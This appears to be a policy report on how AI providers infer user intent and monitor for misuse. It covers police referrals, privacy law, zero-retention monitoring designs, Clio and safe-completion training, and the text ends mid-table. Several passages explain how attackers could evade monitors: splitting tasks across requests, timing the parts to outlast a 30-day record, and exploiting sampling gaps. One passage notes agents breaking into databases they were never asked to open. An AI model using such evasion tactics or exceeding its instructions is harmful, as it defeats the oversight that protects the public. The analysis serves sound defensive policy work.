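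An average false-positive rate can hide how unevenly the errors are distributed. Suppose that a million harmless users include 20,000 security professionals, and that a monitor wrongly flags 10 percent of the professionals and 0.5 percent of everyone else. It then wrongly flags 2,000 professionals and 4,900 other people. The provider could accurately report a false-positive rate of 0.7 percent, even though professionals make up 2 percent of the users and 29 percent of those wrongly flagged.

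Dialect can have a similar effect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The people who labeled the training data had often misread the dialect, and the classifiers learned their mistakes. That study concerns offensive language, not misuse of AI models, and today's classifiers are much better. But an intent classifier also learns from somebody's labels, and a reader who doesn't know how the writer normally talks can misread a threat at least as easily as an insult.

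Violent language is especially hard to judge. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. Novelists write about it, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love. People with such thoughts may describe them in detail out of horror, so a monitor that treats detail as evidence of planning would tend to flag these users.

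To find such differences, a provider would have to measure its error rates separately for each group. That creates a privacy problem, because the provider may have to learn its users' professions, languages or diagnoses.

### Asking less

People may decide not to ask a question if they know someone might judge it. The best evidence comes from outside AI. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits fell by nearly 30 percent. Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal and mostly harmless, so people with nothing to hide probably accounted for much of the drop.

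The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. People may fear a company less than an intelligence agency, and many don't realize that a company can read their chats, so the effect could be small now and grow as more arrests make the news.

Intent inference may also discourage people from explaining themselves. A father who worries about being wrongly suspected might ask for the toxic dose of a medicine without mentioning his toddler. The model then gives a less useful answer, and the provider has less evidence that he is harmless.

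### Reports to the police

The most serious use of an inferred goal is to report the user for it. In late September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, and a human review team reported them to law enforcement. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) says that deputies arrested her at home without incident. She faces a felony charge under a state law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism.

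Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for "key phrases and potentially threatening content". If that is accurate, something close to a surface filter may have started the process, and the reviewers judged intent. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says the company considered the threat credible. Anthropic had not commented publicly when these reports appeared, so the account comes almost entirely from the authorities.

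The messages are strong evidence for text alone, since they named a target and mentioned a weapon, but they don't show whether she meant to act on them. The sheriff said that she later described using AI like a "diary". That comparison matters because the Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, and a paper diary wouldn't normally qualify. A court might decide that a chat does because the provider's staff can read it, in which case the monitoring that detected the messages would also be part of the reason they counted as an offense.

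OpenAI faces the opposite complaint in Canada. In June 2025, its automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. More than seven months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Global News.

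O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. At the time, the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account.

No one disputes that OpenAI banned the account without alerting the police, but sources disagree about who made that decision and how much the messages revealed. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, describes an internal debate in which some employees urged the company to alert the police. In a September 2026 lawsuit, the province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Teachers, students and a principal have also sued, alleging that OpenAI knew about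 the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team for overruling the recommendation, and OpenAI denies the claims (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

No court has tested these allegations. The messages remain secret, and Weichel reports that OpenAI refused the province's request for them. Wilkins writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, but outsiders can't check that without the messages.

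OpenAI has since loosened its rules, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will refer the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of February 26, which would put it before the attack. But she doesn't mention any review of closed cases, and a looser rule could have helped only if someone had applied it to the old account, which would have required OpenAI to keep the messages of people it had decided not to report.

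In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had to decide which accounts to report among all those that looked similar, without knowing what would happen afterwards. The company hasn't said how many there were. If there were five, reporting them all would have been an obvious choice in retrospect, but if there were 5,000, the police would have had to find one attacker among thousands of people who were mostly angry, ill or writing fiction.

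In a third case, a report led to the detention of a man whose guilt is in doubt. The man, a farmer in Brazil, allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government, and he spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet, according to Rijo. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

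If the lawyer is right that the model's replies are missing, that is a serious flaw. What looks like a plan may be part of a story, or the model may have suggested the worst details itself. Anthropic's exchange classifier needed the request to interpret the answer, and an investigator likewise needs the answers to interpret the requests.

OpenAI cites this case as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plots. The son may well be alive because of the report, but it's also possible that the man would never have done anything. The outcome so far doesn't show which is true.

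### Warning others or keeping confidences

Psychotherapists have faced this dilemma for decades. In 1969, a student in California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who recognizes a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

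The argument for extending such a duty to AI companies is that they may be the only ones who know about the danger, and a phone call is a small burden compared with a death. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account also shows why a ban isn't an adequate substitute. A dangerous person can open a new account after a ban, and the company may lose sight of what they do next. British Columbia argues in its court filing that "one telephone call" could have prevented the attack, but this is uncertain because the police would then have had to find grounds to act.

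Van Dort proposes a legal duty to report credible threats, modeled on the US rules for child abuse material. Companies would send serious cases to a tipline, experts would assess them, and the police might become involved only after that. The existing child abuse law fines the largest companies up to $850,000 for failing to report, but doesn't require them to search for anything.

The child abuse rules are a poor model in one respect. A reviewer can usually recognize an illegal image by looking at it, and a fingerprint can identify a known one, but judging a threat requires predicting what someone will do. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026, and a law that fined companies for missing threats but never for reporting harmless people could produce a similarly large number of much less reliable reports. Because the duty would begin only once a company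 knew of a threat, it might also encourage some companies not to look.

Confidentiality may protect safety as well as privacy, because someone who can talk about violent thoughts may be less likely to act on them. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compares US states that required therapists to warn of dangerous patients with states that didn't, and estimates that the mandatory laws increased homicides by 5 percent. The laws may have led dangerous patients to stop talking to therapists, or made therapists less willing to treat them. The estimate is suggestive at best, since the states differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

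Reporting a user to the police can also cause harm directly. OpenAI has pointed out the risk of sending police to people who have broken no law, and Van Dort accepts that a frightened person's reaction can make the situation worse. O'Leary writes of "hundreds of millions" of users. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, and knows them, sees them in person and can question them, so even a very careful company would misjudge more people than any therapist could.

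Therapists also owe their patients strict confidentiality, and the duty to warn is a narrow exception to it. Chatbot users have no comparable protection, and a law that copied only the duty to warn would not give them any.

The case for mandatory reporting is strongest when someone has an explicit plan against an identifiable target and appears able to carry it out. The evidence doesn't yet support a general duty to report beyond such cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes a small team of reviewers who decide whether a user poses "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". An independent group of experts could check these decisions with less fear of bad publicity.

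Knowing what happens after a report would also help. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the 28 emergency requests it received from authorities in the previous six months. Rijo notes that the company hasn't said how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing those figures.

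### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates profiling, which it defines as using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their behavior or reliability. Estimating a user's goal from their messages fits that definition.

A provider needs a legal ground for profiling users. The usual candidate is its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, which it must weigh against users' rights. It must also tell users about the profiling, collect only the data it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Users can object, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

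Stricter rules apply to sensitive inferences. The GDPR restricts the use of data about health, politics, religion and sexuality, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this includes data revealing such things indirectly. A monitor that deduces an addiction from someone's questions could fall under these rules even if the person never mentioned it, in which case a legitimate interest alone wouldn't justify the processing. The GDPR separately restricts data about criminal offenses, but it's less clear whether this covers a guess about a crime that nobody has committed.

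Another rule generally bars companies from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly agreed. Closing an account that someone needs for work might count as significant, but refusing a single request probably wouldn't. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to suspicion scores.

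The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Its Stored Communications Act, from 1986, mainly restricts whom a provider may give messages to, and doesn't stop the provider from analyzing messages on its own systems. A provider may disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. Van Dort stresses that the Act permits such a report but never requires one, and that Canadian law does the same. In her view, OpenAI therefore acted legally in both countries when it didn't report the Tumbler Ridge account.

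This exception matters because police generally need a judge to approve a warrant before they can force a provider to hand over the content of messages, but no judge reviews a voluntary report in advance.

Company policies can allow more disclosure than the Act's emergency exception does. Constantin quotes Anthropic's privacy policy as allowing disclosure to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", but the exception doesn't cover property. The Act also allows disclosure with consent, and Anthropic might argue that users consent by accepting the policy. Courts haven't settled whether the Act, which was written with email and remote storage in mind, applies to chatbots, so Anthropic might also argue that it doesn't.

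The EU goes further than North America on reporting as well. Its Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is uncertain whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosted content. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, published under the Act, lists ChatGPT Search as a covered service. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urge the Canadian government to bring chatbots under a planned online safety law, so that companies no longer set the reporting threshold alone.

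### Contesting an inference

A user's options after a wrong inference depend on how the provider acted on it. If the provider refused a request, the user can explain or rephrase it. If the provider closed the account, the user can appeal to the company. In the EU, the user can also demand that a person reconsider the closure if it was a significant automated decision that the GDPR allows on the basis of a contract or consent.

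A silent flag is much harder to contest because the user doesn't know about it. Europeans can ask for a copy of their data, and California's privacy law treats inferences about a person as personal information that the person may request. But providers have a good reason to keep the details vague, since an explanation that helps an innocent user contest a flag would also help an attacker avoid one.

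A user wrongly reported to the police has no real way to appeal. The Stored Communications Act doesn't require a provider to notify a user when it reports an emergency, so the user may learn of the report only when officers arrive. After that, the user must rely on the police, prosecutors and courts to correct the mistake.

Even proof of innocence may not get an account restored. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed an infection on his toddler's body so that a doctor could assess it. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his accounts. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the accounts, as Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022. The software had classified the pictures by their content, but knowing why he took them would have cleared him. A provider that ignores intent can therefore also harm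 innocent people, especially if its appeals process excludes evidence of intent.

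## Monitoring designs that limit what the provider sees

A monitor can link someone's requests over time only if the system stores something about the earlier ones. Zero data retention (ZDR), the promise not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them, conflicts with this kind of monitoring. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to resolve the conflict by changing where the record is kept and who can read it.

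### What zero data retention promises

Under Anthropic's original arrangement, now called Legacy ZDR, the company doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The model still has to process the text to answer, and classifiers can check it then. But the company can't go back to the exchange later if another request makes it look different.

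Zero data retention has always had exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep automatically flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Both companies offer zero data retention only to business customers they approve. OpenAI normally keeps other API users' logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse.

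Keeping only the classifiers' scores wouldn't be enough to catch a split task, because each part gets a low score and a list of low scores looks like an ordinary user's history. The vectors that TwinGate stores are more useful, but they also reveal more. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed 92 percent of short passages exactly from their vectors. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system must retain some information to detect behavior over time.

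The table follows a flagged conversation through the three designs of 2026.

| | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and date | Anthropic, June 9 | OpenAI, previewed August 19 | Anthropic, announced September 1 |
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
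| Who holds the keys | The company storing the text, though some customers can add their own | OpenAI, but its key isn't enough if the customer adds another | The customer |
| What runs on the text | Classifiers that compare many requests | Automated review of related interactions | Automated review of a rolling window of traffic |
| What the provider's staff get | The flagged text | The type and severity of the risk | The customer's report, without the text |
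| Who investigates | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer | The customer's security team |
| How the customer can respond | Ask Anthropic in writing to look at the conversation | Send OpenAI the relevant text | Report its findings to Anthropic |

### Anthropic's 30-day retention

Anthropic introduced the retention requirement with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it also applies to later models of similar ability. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept for safety purposes. Organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), however, could use the new models only in workspaces where they accepted retention.

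Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives several examples of misuse that a provider can detect only by keeping records. In one, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Others are espionage and data extortion, where the requests may have little in common. Anthropic also wants to detect people using stolen customer logins, which requires some record of how each customer normally behaves.

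Anthropic employees can't read a retained conversation unless a system flags it for potential serial harm or the customer asks in writing. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers can read it, using software that prevents them from copying or downloading the text. Every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't change. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

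These protect well against a curious or dishonest employee, but less well against a court order, which can cover any text the company can read.

The time limit also gives patient attackers a way to avoid detection. Suppose someone splits a task into six parts and sends one every 12 days. A monitor with a 30-day record would never have more than three parts at once, unless it had flagged an earlier one and kept it longer. Most attackers probably want their answers sooner, but a state intelligence service might be willing to wait.

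In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its retention requirement would be unpopular and that it might lose business, especially if competitors didn't adopt the same rule. But it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt the requirement.

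### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also keeps a record but stores it where OpenAI's staff can't read it. At a briefing, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example of what the system should catch. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

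Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, describes what happens to those conversations. If a safety classifier refers the first one for review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is, but no copy of the text.

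Automated software can then examine the two conversations together. If it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff don't see the text even when the system flags it. A customer can choose to send them the text to appeal or explain.

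The way the system selects records could limit what it detects. The requests in a good decomposition attack contain nothing that would make a classifier refer them, so they would enter the record mainly through sampling. If the system samples 10 percent of ordinary requests, it has only an 11 percent chance of recording at least two parts of a six-part attack. OpenAI can improve on this by making its classifier refer even very slightly suspicious requests, as Anthropic's probe does. But the more requests it refers, the more text the customer has to store.

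The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details weren't public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. The phased rollout began on September 22, according to Convective.

The documentation also lists a second version, Private Retention, which keeps the encrypted records on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI can impose it by notifying a customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for ordinary ZDR. The August announcement described OpenAI-hosted storage with customer-controlled keys, so that staff would be unable to read the text. The current terms instead exclude the text from human review "unless required by applicable law". Prohibiting staff from reading the text protects it less than making them unable to, so a customer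 in this position has reason to find out exactly who can decrypt its records.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) 13 days after OpenAI's preview. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from companies that found it hard to use the models with sensitive data.

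Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, helped with the design. These customers were used to monitoring and wanted help monitoring AI agents, but they had difficulty with another company storing and reading the data. A bank that adds such a company may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts, and strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports.

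EFS therefore leaves the text in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. The monitoring can also catch agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database their user never asked them to open.

When the software detects a threat, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the customer's security team can retrieve the case from its own storage or feed it into its existing security alert software. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's version of the service,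 the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stay within its systems.

Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said that his industry needs these safeguards (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data. With EFS in force, customers also can't submit new batches of requests for later processing or use Anthropic's hosted service for running agents.

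The public beta opened on November 23. In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so for up to 12 weeks some of them used its most capable generally available models without the record it had called essential in August. The decision suggests retention was less essential for some customers than for others. Anthropic may have thought the risk was small because these were established companies and its other safeguards still applied.

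The 30-day rule remains in force and, as of December 2026, also applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. EFS is the main way for a customer with ZDR to meet it. In August, Gogia described the two companies' approaches as opposites, with Anthropic wanting enough text to investigate a case and OpenAI leaving the investigation to the customer. EFS has since removed most of that difference.

### Trusting software that customers can't inspect

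Customers who hold the encryption keys still have to let the monitor use them, because it must decrypt text to classify it. The protection therefore depends on what the software does while the text is readable.

Some assurance can come from hardware. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation, which can work together roughly as follows:

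1. An auditor inspects the monitoring program and records its exact fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the program.
2. A processor runs the program in a sealed part of its memory, which even the machine's operator can't read.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the program it is running.
4. The customer's system checks the signature and the fingerprint, and releases the decryption key only if both are right.

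This makes it much harder for the provider to swap in a program that copies the text. It proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless, so the customer still has to trust the auditor. Publishing the program would let everyone check it, but would also let attackers practice against the classifier until they found something it missed. Providers also have to revise their monitors as attacks change, and each revision produces a new fingerprint that someone has to approve. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the problems these systems still face.

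The objection is weaker than it first seems, because customers with ordinary ZDR already trust the provider's software with every request. The provider's machines have to decrypt each request because the model can't answer encrypted text, and only the provider's promise and its security controls prevent a copy from being kept. The new systems add a stored record, a second program that reads it, and an outgoing signal.

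Customers can at least limit how much information each alert carries. If an alert has one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts. Each conveys log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is less than one letter of ordinary computer text uses. A malicious program would need about 1,000 such alerts to leak a paragraph. Customers could enforce this limit by checking the format of outgoing alerts, without knowing how the classifier works.

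Even a few bits of information about a conversation can do damage. An alert that reads "biological weapons, high severity" next to the name of a drug company is a serious accusation, and OpenAI may act on it without seeing the conversation. If the alert is false, the company's best defense is to hand over the research that it used ZDR to protect. A law firm might not be allowed to disclose its conversations. Privacy then makes the decision less accurate, because neither side can show the other the evidence.

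### When the customer investigates

Gogia says that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. A large bank already has people who do this work, but a small software company may have nobody, and its alerts could go unread. If the company ran 100,000 harmless conversations a month through a monitor with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, it would get 100 false alerts. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take one employee more than a week.

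Anthropic's reply is that customers asked for this, because their own teams already have the training and clearance to see the data. A better argument is that the customer can often judge intent better than the provider when the misuse comes from an employee or an intruder. If a phishing email could be the work of either a security team or an attacker, the customer's investigators can look up whether anyone ordered a test. They can also ask an employee whether a suspicious request was really theirs, which is a quick way to discover a stolen password.

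These designs protect the customer, usually an organization, rather than the person typing, so users won't necessarily prefer them. An employee who asks a work chatbot about an illness might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation than a colleague, because being fired by the employer would be worse than having an account closed by Anthropic.

Having customers investigate misuse instead of the provider also splits up the evidence. The hacktivist who used stolen API keys against European political parties could have appeared in several companies' records. Each company would see only its own part of the activity, and might replace the key and close the case. Anthropic could connect the incidents only if its automated systems compared traffic across customers, or if the customers' reports were detailed enough to show the similarities.

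The arrangement is weakest when the customer itself misuses the model. The operator of the virus research platform described earlier used a service with zero data retention. If EFS had been monitoring that traffic, the Safety Case would have gone to the operator, who could have dismissed it as a false alarm.

Providers have several partial safeguards. They approve customers before offering these arrangements, which keeps out anyone who can't pass as a legitimate business. OpenAI can restrict a customer based on alerts alone, and a customer that keeps triggering alerts will look suspicious whatever it reports. Because OpenAI keeps an index of the records, it should also be able to tell if a customer has deleted one early.

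OpenAI's strongest answer is a procedure called Safety Retention, which lets it withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep what its classifiers flag and have people read it. This seems a sensible compromise, since it reserves human reading for customers that have already given some cause for concern. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a customer that is misusing the models a chance to leave.

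Anthropic's terms are less clear on this point. They allow the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR", which would be useful against a dishonest customer. But Pogorelec reports that under EFS, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data reach the customer's storage, and their staff can't review the data. These statements conflict if they apply to the same conversation, and an honest customer would want to know which one holds.

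### Consumers and the study of groups

None of these protections covers consumers, who are the people most likely to share private thoughts with a chatbot or ask it about their health. OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic excludes its consumer plans too.

Apart from cost, the exclusion has a practical reason. A company can investigate its employees, but a consumer has no security department, so the alert would go to the suspect. Someone else would have to read the conversation, currently the provider. An independent body could do it instead, although users might find its staff just as intrusive.

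Anthropic has used a different approach on consumer conversations, studying them in groups to hide the individuals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which a model first summarizes each conversation and extracts features such as its topic, leaving out identifying details. Software converts the summaries into vectors and groups the similar ones. A model then writes a title and description for each group, again without private details, and the system discards groups that contain too few people. It arranges the remaining groups into broader categories, and a final check removes any description that might still identify someone. Analysts see the descriptions but not the conversations.

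Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

Clio has helped Anthropic find misuse, including a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules. It has also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers, which had missed some harmful content when users asked for a translation and had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who were calculating the damage from an attack. Finding such errors doesn't require knowing who the users are, so Clio can be used for this with very little loss of privacy.

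It is much less suited to finding a dangerous individual, because the minimum group size that protects people's privacy also hides individuals who misuse the system. If a group had to include at least 1,000 accounts, the 29 accounts that produced fake news in Bangladesh would not appear in the results unless the system grouped them with harmless users. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal them, but it would also reveal small groups of harmless people with unusual problems. Once Anthropic has found a suspicious group, it still has to trace the accounts behind it before it can ban anyone.

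Hierarchical summarization, which Sumers and colleagues developed for monitoring Claude's use of computers, makes that step easier. A model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes those summaries to describe a broader pattern of use. For example, a summary of thousands of individually harmless clicks on advertisements may reveal a click farm, which fakes interest in ads for money. A reviewer can read the overall summary first and open the underlying conversations only when the pattern looks suspicious.

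Under this design, no person reads most users' conversations, but users get less protection than they do with Clio because the summaries are meant to lead reviewers to particular conversations. A summary may also state a purpose that the user never mentioned, and a reviewer who doesn't open the conversation can't tell if that purpose is wrong.

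## Judging the answer or verifying the person instead

Most of the monitoring described so far depends on guessing what a user wants. Providers can rely less on that guess by limiting the detail the model gives anyone, asking users to prove who they are, or withholding the most dangerous abilities.

### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse depending on the intent a prompt implied. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical figures about setting off a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise. It refused the other, which sounded slightly more like a request for instructions, but an attacker could have gotten the figures by trying both wordings.

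Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, teaches a model to answer harmless requests in full. When a full answer would be risky, the model gives general guidance without working details. When even general guidance would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model reads each prompt together with OpenAI's written policy on the subject, then writes out its reasoning and a reply. After another model has filtered out the unsafe replies, the new model learns to produce the same reasoning and replies from the prompt alone. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is their product:

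r = h × s

A seriously unsafe reply has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns very little because it helps nobody. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the same goal.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behavior to match. It used to judge whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing, and now judges whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier.

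### One question at three levels of detail

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars that unlock without a key press. The table shows four possible replies, with invented scores.

| Reply | What it contains | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | An apology | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview | Thieves extend the key's radio signal, so keep the key away from the front door | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
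| Technical explanation | Which design features make some cars vulnerable, and how newer cars resist | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Working instructions | Equipment, settings and steps for a particular car | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

These scores train the model to favor the overview. A worried owner gets nearly everything he needs, and a thief learns little that he couldn't have read in a newspaper. The model doesn't have to identify which of them is asking. But an engineer who tests locks for a car manufacturer gets the same overview, which is useless to her.

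The formula is also less strict than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to be as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a higher helpfulness score can compensate for a lower safety score. If the safety score of the technical explanation were 0.8 instead of 0.7, its reward would be 0.64 and training would favor it over the perfectly safe overview.

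Intent still matters in one case, when a user openly states a harmful goal. Under the policy, the model should then refuse even general information that it would give anyone else. A thief can avoid the refusal by not mentioning his plans, but he then gets only that general information.

### How well safe completions work

OpenAI compared the two kinds of training in a controlled experiment with two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each, and an AI grader judged the replies.

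GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training also improved safety on dual-use prompts but made little difference on malicious ones, so some of GPT-5's advantage probably comes from its being a better model.

The grader used the same kind of written policy that the models had trained on, which might have favored the new method. OpenAI therefore also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without showing them the policy.

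| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety. In the controlled comparison, the grader's helpfulness score also rose on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and general safety information scores 2, so the rise may mostly reflect refusals that include an explanation.

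The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

There is less evidence about later models. Tests by Uppaal and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 still gave too much information in some dual-use cases, and that the middle option, general guidance, can be harmful even when it is vague. OpenAI still trains its models, including GPT-6 Astra, to refuse some requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which describes a broader move toward judging outputs, likewise keeps the model's decision about when to refuse and adds explanations and safe alternatives.

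Safe-completion training does little to stop a decomposition attack. The scoring models evaluate one reply to one prompt, and each part of a well-split task has a harmless reply, so the model earns a high reward for answering it. The training helps only if some part requires details that the policy forbids giving to anyone. Its great advantage is privacy, because the model can decide how much to say without the user's history, identity or any stored record.

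### Verified access

The lock engineer could get a fuller answer if she could prove what she does for a living. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced or expanded verified access for people like her.

OpenAI's program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." Individuals go through a government ID check and others like those at a bank, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The company has since added higher tiers for people who provide more evidence that they are defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. The program supports work such as analyzing malware and checking whether reported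 flaws and their fixes are real, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

Anthropic has three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it updated in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
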